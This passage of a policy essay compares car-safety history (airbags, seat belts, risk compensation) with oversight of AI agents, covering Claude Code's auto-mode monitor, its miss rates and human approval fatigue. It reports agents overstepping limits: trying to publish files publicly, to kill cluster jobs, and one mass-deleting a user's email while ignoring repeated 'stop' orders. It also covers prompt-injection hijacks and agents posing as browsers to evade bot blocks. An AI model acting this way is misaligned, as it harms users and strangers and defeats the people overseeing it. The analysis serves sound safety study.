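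The court also faulted NHTSA's reasoning about the belts, by five votes to four. People have to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas a detachable automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until somebody detaches it, so inertia favours safety. The agency had assumed, without explaining why, that people would use the two at similar rates. The four dissenters thought its explanation adequate on this point, and considered a new administration's different priorities a legitimate reason to re-examine an old rule. The majority's reasoning about inertia applies equally to software. The fact that a deployer can turn off a default sandbox is a poor reason to assume it will give no more protection than one the deployer has to turn on.

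The ruling sent the question back to the Department of Transportation without requiring airbags. The department could in principle have repealed the standard again if it gave better reasons.

### How airbags finally spread

In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's second Secretary of Transportation, issued a compromise rule. Makers had to fit passive restraints to 10% of their cars in the 1987 model year, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989, and all cars built from September 1989. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. To encourage airbags, the rule counted each car with a passive system other than belts as one and a half cars, so a maker could meet the first target with airbags in 6.67% of its cars.

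The escape clause gave makers a strong reason to push for the belt laws they had recommended since the early 1970s. They set up and funded Traffic Safety Now to lobby the states, and within a few years most Americans lived in states with belt laws. But the federal rule counted only laws that met certain minimum conditions, and too few did, so the passive-restraint requirement stayed in force alongside the belt laws.

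Makers could still have met the rule with $40 belts, and at first many did. Then buyers began to ask for airbags. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its American-built cars by the 1990 model year and advertised them heavily. Its chairman, Iacocca, had earlier complained about airbags to Nixon. In 1991 Congress ended the choice of methods and required airbags in both front seats of every new car from September 1997, the start of the 1998 model year, and in light trucks a year later. Most new cars had a driver airbag well before that deadline.

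One reading of this history is that makers resisted a useful device for two decades. They built about 12,000 airbag cars in the years after the 1971 delay. According to NHTSA, no company then offered airbags to the American public from 1976 until Mercedes-Benz began offering a driver airbag on some 1984 models. Mercedes had already sold about 25,000 such cars in Europe, so the technology existed throughout the later part of that gap.

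Albaum accepts that carmakers resisted airbags but emphasises that customers came to demand them. Dole's rule did not specify airbags, but customers preferred them to automatic belts because they believed airbags were safer. Demand then led carmakers to install airbags more widely and sooner than the rule required. Airbags also spread through Canada, Australia and much of Europe without a mandate, because people had seen how well they worked in American cars. Albaum concludes that regulation and markets "are not simple opposites", and warns that a single case cannot establish a general rule.

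The two readings fit together fairly well because they describe different stages. Without a rule, airbags were an expensive option that dealers did not promote and few drivers had ever seen work. The rule forced makers to spend money on some kind of passive restraint, which reduced the extra cost of choosing an airbag. It also put enough airbags on the road for people to hear about crashes that drivers had survived. Airbags then spread further because buyers wanted them. Mercedes started before Dole's rule took effect, so airbags might eventually have reached cheaper cars without it, but nothing in the record from 1976 to 1984 suggests that this would have happened quickly.

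### What agent suppliers disclose

Buyers could reward Chrysler for installing airbags because they could tell whether a car had one. An AI agent's safeguards are much harder to see, so demand for them depends on what suppliers publish about them.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what was publicly known at the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. For 25 of the 30, they found no published results from the company's own safety tests. For 23, they found no information about testing by outsiders, and they could document such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Nine had published capability scores.

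The researchers did not test the agents themselves, and a company may run safety tests without publishing them. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments. The figures are also a year old. They are good evidence of what a buyer could find out at the time, but weaker evidence of how safe the agents were.

Suppliers do publish what their customers ask for. All but five of the agents had some documented compliance standard, such as a security certificate that a corporate buyer might demand. But Staufer and colleagues found that protections were generally optional modules on the platforms businesses use to build their own agents. Seven of the 13 business platforms described ways for customers to set up guardrails but mentioned no sandboxing or other containment. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but customers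 can turn this off for agents that start automatically. Four agents, including HubSpot's, had no documented way to stop them while they were running.

Security problems do not seem to have reliably led developers to disclose more about safety. Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or reported concerns. These included Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight of the Index's safety categories, and Manus, which had information in just one. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser with instructions hidden in web pages. Perplexity published research on defending against such attacks, but the Index lists no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

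People who deal with someone else's agent had the least protection. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and the makers of one, Browser Use, advertised its ability to get past systems that block bots. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself. Makers have a commercial reason to omit this safeguard, since websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. ChatGPT Agent shows that identification is feasible. It was the only one of the 30 to attach a cryptographic signature to each request, which lets a website confirm where the request came from.

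### Changes to agents' defaults

OpenClaw had security troubles in early 2026, but it is unclear how far its strict defaults on who can reach an agent were a response to them, because OpenClaw gives no date or reason for those defaults in its security guide. The clearest change to what an agent may do, the April switch to running commands without prompts, weakened safeguards.

The strict settings mostly protect the deployer from intruders. An agent with messaging tools can still write to people in other conversations and on other chat services unless the deployer restricts it. OpenClaw's audit command can list risky settings and repair some of them, but the deployer has to run it.

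Anthropic made a larger voluntary change on 14 August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on those plans for the extra computation, much as GM once absorbed part of the cost of its airbags.

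Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code without being prompted by a public disaster. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists as the first reason that auto mode's check caught dangerous commands better than people did in the company's tests. It also describes three near misses among Anthropic's own staff. In one, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The check stopped both attempts.

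Makers also have commercial reasons to add safeguards. Agents that do not stop to ask can work for hours unattended, and Anthropic reports that auto mode's users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes. Those users chose auto mode themselves, so they may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic also published a comparison with a rival, for which it hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of Codex. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since updated that mode. Even with no automated check, fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the difference came from the models.

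Ford advertised safety in 1956 and gave up within a year. Anthropic's auto mode is an easier safeguard to sell because it saves users time by removing interruptions from every working session, whereas an airbag cost hundreds of dollars and helped a driver only in a crash. Suppliers have good reason to build safeguards that save users time without a mandate, but much less reason to build those that slow an agent down, such as a compulsory pause before it publishes something about a stranger.

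The new default also left gaps. Users can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and administrators can disable it for a whole organisation. Auto mode remained optional at first for large business customers and for developers who reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or other companies' clouds. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change and that it planned to extend the default to these customers and developers within about a month. In late October, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became their organisations' default. Anthropic continued to recommend that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

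Auto mode also checks whether an action fits what the user wants. This helps a user whose agent has misunderstood them or obeyed a hidden instruction. It may do little for someone in Scott Shambaugh's position if the agent's user has told it to hold strong opinions, answer its critics and not ask first.

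## Whether the people in charge of agents watch them carefully

If an automated check follows the user's wishes, it protects strangers only as much as the user chooses to. Making deployers responsible for their agents therefore reduces harm only if it makes them careful. There is a long record of how people in cars treat a simple precaution when it is optional, and researchers have recently begun to measure how closely people watch agents.

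### Belts that drivers left unfastened

In the early 1980s nearly every American car had seat belts, but no state required adult drivers to wear them. *Restraint System Usage in the Traffic Population* (Phillips, 1983) reports that observers who looked into cars stopped at traffic lights and freeway exits in 19 cities saw 13% of drivers wearing belts in 1978 and about 11% in 1979, 1981 and 1982.

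Lichtenstein, a decision researcher, was puzzled that so few motorists wore seat belts when studies showed that most people knew belts worked. One likely reason is that almost every trip ends safely, so drivers who don't wear a belt are rarely hurt as a result.

Education campaigns did little to raise seat belt use. *Alternatives to Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems*, a background paper written for Congress after the 1981 repeal, describes a 1968 campaign in which the National Safety Council received $51.5 million worth of free advertising time. The Council ran similar campaigns in 1972 and 1973, but interviews showed no change in belt use. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, observed 22,000 vehicles and reached the same conclusion about a 1971 radio and television campaign. In Canada, Britain and France, publicity raised belt use slightly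 at best, and the gains soon disappeared. The most optimistic forecast in the background paper was that an all-out campaign could raise belt use to at most 40%.

Supporters of education replied that nobody had tried a long, well-designed campaign. A recent trial gives them some support. In *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022) studied 218 young adults who did not always wear seat belts. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41% said they always did, compared with 20% of those who were not in the programme. But people tend to overstate their belt use. Albaum notes that in the late 1960s a third of motorists claimed to wear belts, while observers saw only a fifth doing so.

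Seat belt reminders in cars did no better than advertising. From January 1972, new cars had to have a buzzer and a flashing light. Observers found 18% of drivers wearing belts in cars with the warning and 16% in cars without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The people who most need voluntary precautions may also be less likely to take them. CDC's 1986 report *Seat Belt Use* found that people who admitted to drunk driving were more likely than others to say they did not use belts regularly. Similarly, deployers who give an agent a belligerent character may be the ones who never read what it posts.

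### After states required belts

New York was the first state to require adults to wear seat belts. Its law took effect in December 1984, and fines of up to $50 followed a month later. *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law* (Rood, Kraichy and McCartt, 1987) found that 16% of front-seat occupants wore belts in October 1984, 57% in April 1985 and 46% in September 1985. Courts convicted more than 30,000 people in 1985, at a steady rate through the year, but drivers increasingly doubted that the police were enforcing the law strictly, which may be why belt use fell.

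Nearly two-thirds of the state's drivers supported the law before it took effect, which means many wanted to be required to do something they were not yet doing.

Other states soon passed laws of their own, and belt use in the 19 cities rose quickly:

| Year | Drivers wearing belts |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 14% |
| 1985 | 21% |
| 1986 | 30% |
| 1987 | 42% |
| 1989 | 46% |
| 1991 | 51% |

Nationally, belt use reached 68% in 1997, and by 2025 it was 91.3% among front-seat occupants, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). CDC credits the combination of legislation, visible policing and public education, and Albaum adds the spread of automatic belts. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults, yet the National Safety Council reports observed use of 78% there, so habit and example can apparently keep use fairly high without a penalty once most people buckle up. But belt use did not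 climb until states began to require it, even though publicity had been running since the 1960s.

A similar duty on deployers would be harder to enforce than a seat-belt law. A police officer can see whether a driver is wearing a belt, but an agent's log can show only that someone approved an action, not whether they read the request first.

### Why permission prompts wear people down

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default showed a permission prompt for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A long task can require hundreds of these approvals. Anthropic says this causes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

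Answering an approval prompt takes more thought than fastening a seat belt, which takes a second or two once per trip. Users have to make a judgement, often while thinking about something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also checking whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. Because nearly every request is harmless, approving without reading nearly always turns out fine, so people learn to keep doing it.

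Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and concludes that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had told the agent to approve everything automatically to avoid a stream of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a set-up script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often a prompt prevented one.

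These cases make it harder to tell a careless deployer from a badly designed platform. The deployer approves the requests, but the platform's designers decide how many the deployer sees and how clearly each one describes the consequences.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode, which hands most of these requests to an automated check, is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

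Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which steps that only read information go ahead without review. A second AI model approves or blocks riskier steps, such as commands, web requests and the use of outside services. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. A separate filter scans the material the agent reads for prompt injections and warns the agent about any it finds.

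Besides destructive actions and leaks, the check is designed to block actions that would weaken security, rely on an unknown source, or interfere with shared systems. Vague instructions don't count as sufficient permission. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the check should stop it, because that job might belong to someone else. The agent isn't allowed to send secrets outside the user's systems, even if the user asks it to. To send them, the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

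When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving actions, or the program stops if no user is present.

The check has two stages to avoid blocking too many harmless actions, which would bring back the interruptions it was meant to remove. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders those flags. In Anthropic's tests on its own staff's work, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

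The full check interrupted users less often than the first pass alone, but it let more dangerous actions through. It missed 17% of a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, while the first pass alone missed about 7%. Because the set was so small, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviewed every action carefully. Whether it improves safety overall therefore depends on how many people review actions that carefully.

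### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic published an experiment on this question in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the new default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

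The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People therefore added almost nothing to the check. If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, as alertly as they did in the study, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

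The testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. The drop fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing of the commands at random, so testers with long sessions may have differed from the others.

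However, fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Shorter sessions or more breaks would not have prevented most of these approvals.

Real deployers may well read more closely than the testers did, because their own files or customers are at stake. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a mistake in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also shows the same pattern as the experiment, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

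Anthropic also chose the commands, built the check and had a commercial interest in the result. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest kind for an automated check to recognise. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic's own figure was 17%, and they attribute the gap to the different kind of work. The 89% therefore applies to one set of commands and does not measure auto mode's reliability in general.

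The choice of commands is less of a problem for the result about human testers. Most of them approved a clearly dangerous command, even though it should be easier for a person to catch than an ambiguous one.

### Fewer and clearer questions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They may still be reviewing carefully, since if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the whole job in ordinary language. The contrast suggests that people review well when an agent asks rarely and about something that matters to them.

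The 39% figure only suggests careful oversight, because people reject plans for many reasons. A user may turn one down because it would take too long or because they have changed their mind. The figure shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would spot a dangerous step.

An independent experiment gives a more favourable picture of human review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds and had each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading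 private information.

The people who judged every action did at least as well as the automated reviewer, and both did better than the people who set rules. Those who judged every action blocked 20 percentage points more overreach than the rule-setters, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more. Yan's counts imply that the rule-setters stopped about 40% of the unwanted actions, which would put the people who judged every action at roughly 60% and the automated reviewer at roughly 54%.

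Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as payments and messages. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous command came once, among requests that gave the tester no reason for suspicion. Real work is closer to Anthropic's study in this respect, since most of what an agent does is harmless.

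Yan's results also cast doubt on the idea that asking less often is enough. The rule-setters saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the first group, yet they approved a larger share of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already at work. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The three designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment cannot show what made the rule-setters more lenient. But it shows that people can write their own safety rules and still approve most of the actions those rules were supposed to stop.

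*From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes several changes to how agents ask for approval. An agent could confirm the goal and scope of a job before starting, then ask only about risky actions, with some actions forbidden outright. It could also save checkpoints so that a user who missed a mistake could undo it. Nobody has yet shown that these changes lead to better decisions. Most of them are also for the platform's developers to make, because a deployer can decide to pay attention but cannot easily change what a prompt says or when it appears.

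Employers could at least test how well their staff pay attention, though a hobbyist working alone has nobody to run such a test. Many companies send employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and a firm could similarly plant a harmless fake request among an agent's prompts. The results would give a court or an insurer some evidence about whether a deployer was really supervising its agent.

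### The inbox case

Deployers who take precautions can still choose ones that fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, ending her instruction with "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, so she moved on to her real one. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and screenshots on his weblog.

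The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a conversation that has become too long for the model to handle. The agent lost Yue's instruction during compaction and began deleting messages in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept going. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

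IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that the agent afterwards sent an apology and a promise that it would not happen again. The promise was also just text in a conversation, so another compaction could have removed it too.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). At the conference the article describes, AI researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone could confidently delegate to such systems if a safety director had trouble with them. Both reactions are reasonable. Yue could have relied on an approval rule in the platform's settings, the kind of control that Singapore's regulator recommended three months later. But she had done much of what people ask of a careful deployer. She tested the agent on something unimportant first, told it plainly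 to wait for permission, and noticed within minutes that something was wrong.

Yue's trial run could not have revealed the problem, because compaction began only when the inbox was large. Deployers often test an agent on a small sample for good reasons, but such a test will miss faults that appear only at larger sizes. Yue also had no warning that her instruction was gone until messages began to disappear.

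This is one person's account of one evening, so it can't show how often such instructions fail. It does show that they can fail even when the user is careful and has a strong motive. The emails were Yue's own, so the threat of a lawsuit would hardly have given her a stronger reason to protect them. Yan also discusses the case and concludes that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily enforce a limit, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late.

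An approval rule in the platform's code would have survived the compaction. Yue's messages from the phone would also have stopped the agent if the platform's software had treated "stop" as a command, instead of leaving the response to the model.

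## Whether protection leads people to take more risk

An approval rule in the platform's code would have protected Yue's inbox, but it might also have changed how she used the agent. Someone who knows the platform will stop a mass deletion may connect a large inbox sooner, or check on the agent less often. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because they are better protected, which cancels part or all of the protection. If the effect is strong enough, a rule requiring safeguards could leave total harm unchanged, or shift it onto other people.

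### Peltzman's argument

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this idea to cars in a 1975 paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. American regulators had recently required devices such as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman objected that these studies ignored how drivers would respond to the devices.

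In Peltzman's account, a driver trades safety against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and whatever else a driver gains by giving up some safety. The same speed carries less risk of death in a safer car, so drivers have reason to choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, gives a simple model of this. Driving intensity is D = S × R, where S is the car's safety and R is the accident risk the driver accepts. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and chooses R to make (1 − R) × D as large as possible. With S = 1, the best choice is a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.) If S doubles, the driver in the model doubles the intensity and keeps the risk at 50%, so the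 safer car saves nobody. An engineer would expect the driver to keep the same intensity, which would halve the risk to 25%.

That result comes from the formula the textbook chose. Substituting S × R for D gives S × R × (1 − R), which is largest at R = 50% whatever the value of S. With other preferences, the driver would use part of the improvement to drive faster and keep the rest as added safety. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some offset, but we need evidence to know how much.

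### Partial and full offset

Suppose seat belts cut an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 45%, and everyone starts wearing one. If drivers then have 10% more crashes, occupants' risk of dying is still about 40% lower than before, because 0.55 × 1.10 is about 0.6. This is a partial offset, since crashes would have to rise by about 82% to cancel the whole benefit.

A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths rise in line with crashes, they increase by 10% in the first case and 82% in the second. Total deaths can also stay the same while some shift from people inside cars to people outside them. In a country with 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside, a 65% rise in crashes would leave the total at 40,000, with about 3,200 fewer deaths inside cars and 3,200 more outside.

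One test of whether seat belts make drivers careless is whether more pedestrians and cyclists die as more drivers buckle up. Their deaths reflect only any change in driving, whereas deaths inside cars also reflect the protection that belts provide.

### What Peltzman found

Peltzman used past trends in road deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulations. His estimate was about the same as the actual rate. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he stated most confidently, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The figures over time also suggested that the regulations had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents, although a comparison between places did not show this pattern.

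Other researchers soon criticized the statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to support the predictions Peltzman partly relied on. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in time-series data, but the devices' engineering effects seemed to far outweigh it.

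Peltzman later conceded much of the statistical criticism. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he called the paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. Though he has never advised against wearing seat belts, he said his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

### Belt laws as a test

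States passed seat belt laws at different times after New York's in 1984, which allowed a better test. Researchers could account for national trends, such as safer cars, by comparing changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that had not.

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) builds on a 1991 study by Evans and Graham of traffic deaths in the 50 states from 1975 to 1987. Evans and Graham allowed for lasting differences between states and found that belt laws reduced occupant deaths about as much as engineers would predict. They also found weak evidence of more deaths among some people outside cars, but the increase was small compared with the lives saved. Their data covered only the first few years of the laws, and they cautioned that drivers might take several more years to adjust fully. The data also did not include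 how many people wore belts.

Cohen and Einav had figures on belt use, mostly from roadside observation, for all the states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. This created a new difficulty, because people are more likely to buckle up where and when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful in a simple comparison. The table gives the change in deaths per mile driven that went with a 10% increase in belt use, for example from 50% of people to 55%.

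| Method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | up 1.1% | up 1.6% |
| Allowing for lasting differences between states | down 0.5% | down 1.2% |
| Using only the changes in belt use that laws produced | down 1.3% | down 0.4%, which could be chance |

The first row looks like strong support for Peltzman, and Cohen and Einav think figures like these led some earlier researchers to accept his theory. To avoid the problem in the third row, they first estimated how much each kind of law raised belt use. The increase was about 11 percentage points where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, and about 22 points where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Cohen and Einav then compared deaths with the belt use predicted from the laws, which leaves out people's own decisions to buckle up on dangerous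 roads.

This works only if legislatures did not pass the laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav looked for such a trend and found none, and the history suggests that the timing depended on politics and legislative calendars. The laws must also have affected deaths only by changing belt use. That is harder to check, because a campaign accompanying a new law could have made drivers more careful and so hidden some risk compensation.

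The estimate for people outside cars is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a 2.8% fall in their deaths to a 2% rise. At the upper end, a 10% increase in belt use would cause about 100 more deaths a year outside cars and prevent about 465 inside, an offset of roughly a fifth. Cohen and Einav also ran the analysis in a different mathematical form, and its margin of error allows for an offset of about two-fifths. The study therefore makes a full offset very unlikely, but it cannot exclude a modest rise in deaths outside cars.

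The test could also miss drivers who endanger mainly themselves, for instance by speeding on an empty road. Cohen and Einav estimated that a given rise in belt use saves less than half as many lives as NHTSA estimated. Risk compensation by such drivers could explain part of the gap. Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to NHTSA's method, which inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes instead of from roadside counts.

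*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis of the laws and extended it to 2019, by which time 21 more states had strengthened theirs. It also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can mislead when laws start at different times and their effects grow. Laws that let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seatbelt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. The estimated effect of weaker laws, which don't allow such stops, depended on the method. In the main results, neither kind of law clearly changed deaths outside cars.

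Some of the alternative versions showed more deaths outside cars. In one of Cohen and Einav's, stricter laws were associated with a rise of about 9%, which they could not explain. That rise was no longer statistically significant when Anderson and colleagues added the later years. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, three of their four versions showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from a weak law to a strict one. Because of these exceptions, a small effect can't be ruled out, but they don't show that regulation saved nobody, since occupant deaths fell in nearly every version.

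### Where compensation is stronger

Seat belts are only one kind of protection, and other research has found larger responses. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests of car safety policies had found that riskier driving offset some of the safety benefit. Those tests used national or state totals, which cannot show how any particular driver behaved. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (Traynor, 1993) used individual accident reports and concluded that both aggressive and inattentive driving are likely to increase as driving becomes safer. However, accident reports leave out drivers who did not crash.

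The clearest case of added risk-taking fully offsetting safety improvements comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. From 1963 to 1973, safety changes had no effect, on average, on the number of driver casualties. Racing drivers compete on speed, so they have much more to gain from each extra risk than commuters do.

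People who deploy agents may resemble racing drivers in this respect. An automated check lets an agent work while its user does something else, and each extra task can be worth money, so the user might delegate more even without feeling any safer. A seat belt gives a commuter no such reason to make more trips. Strictly speaking, delegating more is risk compensation only when the user does it because they feel safer. But delegating more for either reason creates more chances for something to go wrong, so a regulator would have to count both.

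### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, offers the best-known figures on how people's supervision changes. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that the agent never waited for permission. By the time users reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

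The first figure reflects users giving up a safeguard, the permission prompt, as they learned how the agent behaved. It doesn't show risk compensation, because no safeguard had been added for them to respond to. Some users may have had good reason to trust the agent, while others may have disliked the default from the start and changed it once they found out how.

The figures also compare somewhat different people. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic's published curves group users by experience.

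Interruptions are just as hard to interpret, and a higher rate of them is weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action. Anthropic takes the increase among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring, in which they stop approving each action and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a user who receives no prompts can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. In its sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came because users already had what they needed or had changed their requirements.

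The work was also changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The estimated value of an average task rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent operating software, such as deploying it or configuring a system, grew from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The stakes were probably rising, because a mistake in a live system can do more damage than a mistake in a draft. But these changes came before auto mode became the default in August, so the new default cannot have caused them. Better models and a wider range of users are more likely explanations.

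### Twenty-five per cent more code

Anthropic reports about 25% more code changes among auto mode users on business plans, which is the closest thing to a measurement of the mode's effect on behaviour. If the mode caused the increase, people responded by delegating more.

The figure cannot establish that, because these users had chosen auto mode. Even if auto mode caused all of the increase, users may not have taken more risk. They may have submitted the same kind of work faster because they spent less time answering prompts. To show risk compensation, Anthropic would need to find that users gave the agent more dangerous work, or watched it less, because they believed the check would protect them.

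The 25% still gives a rough idea of how much more work an automated check might bring, which can be compared with the protection it adds.

### How much extra risk would cancel the gain

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116 of the same ones. If auto mode led agents to attempt more dangerous commands, they would have to attempt about 7.8 times as many (910 ÷ 116) before auto mode missed as many as people did and the gain disappeared.

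Suppose agents under manual review attempt 1,000 dangerous commands and people let about 864 through. Auto mode would let through about 110 if behaviour didn't change, and about 138 if attempts rose by 25%, in line with the extra code. Compensation on that scale would cancel only a small part of the improvement. Agents would have to attempt about 7,800 dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as people did.

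The calculation assumes that:

- people review real work about as carefully as the testers did;
- real dangerous commands are as easy to recognise as those in the experiment;
- the check misses the same share of them however much work users delegate;
- a command that the check misses does as much damage, on average, as one that a person misses.

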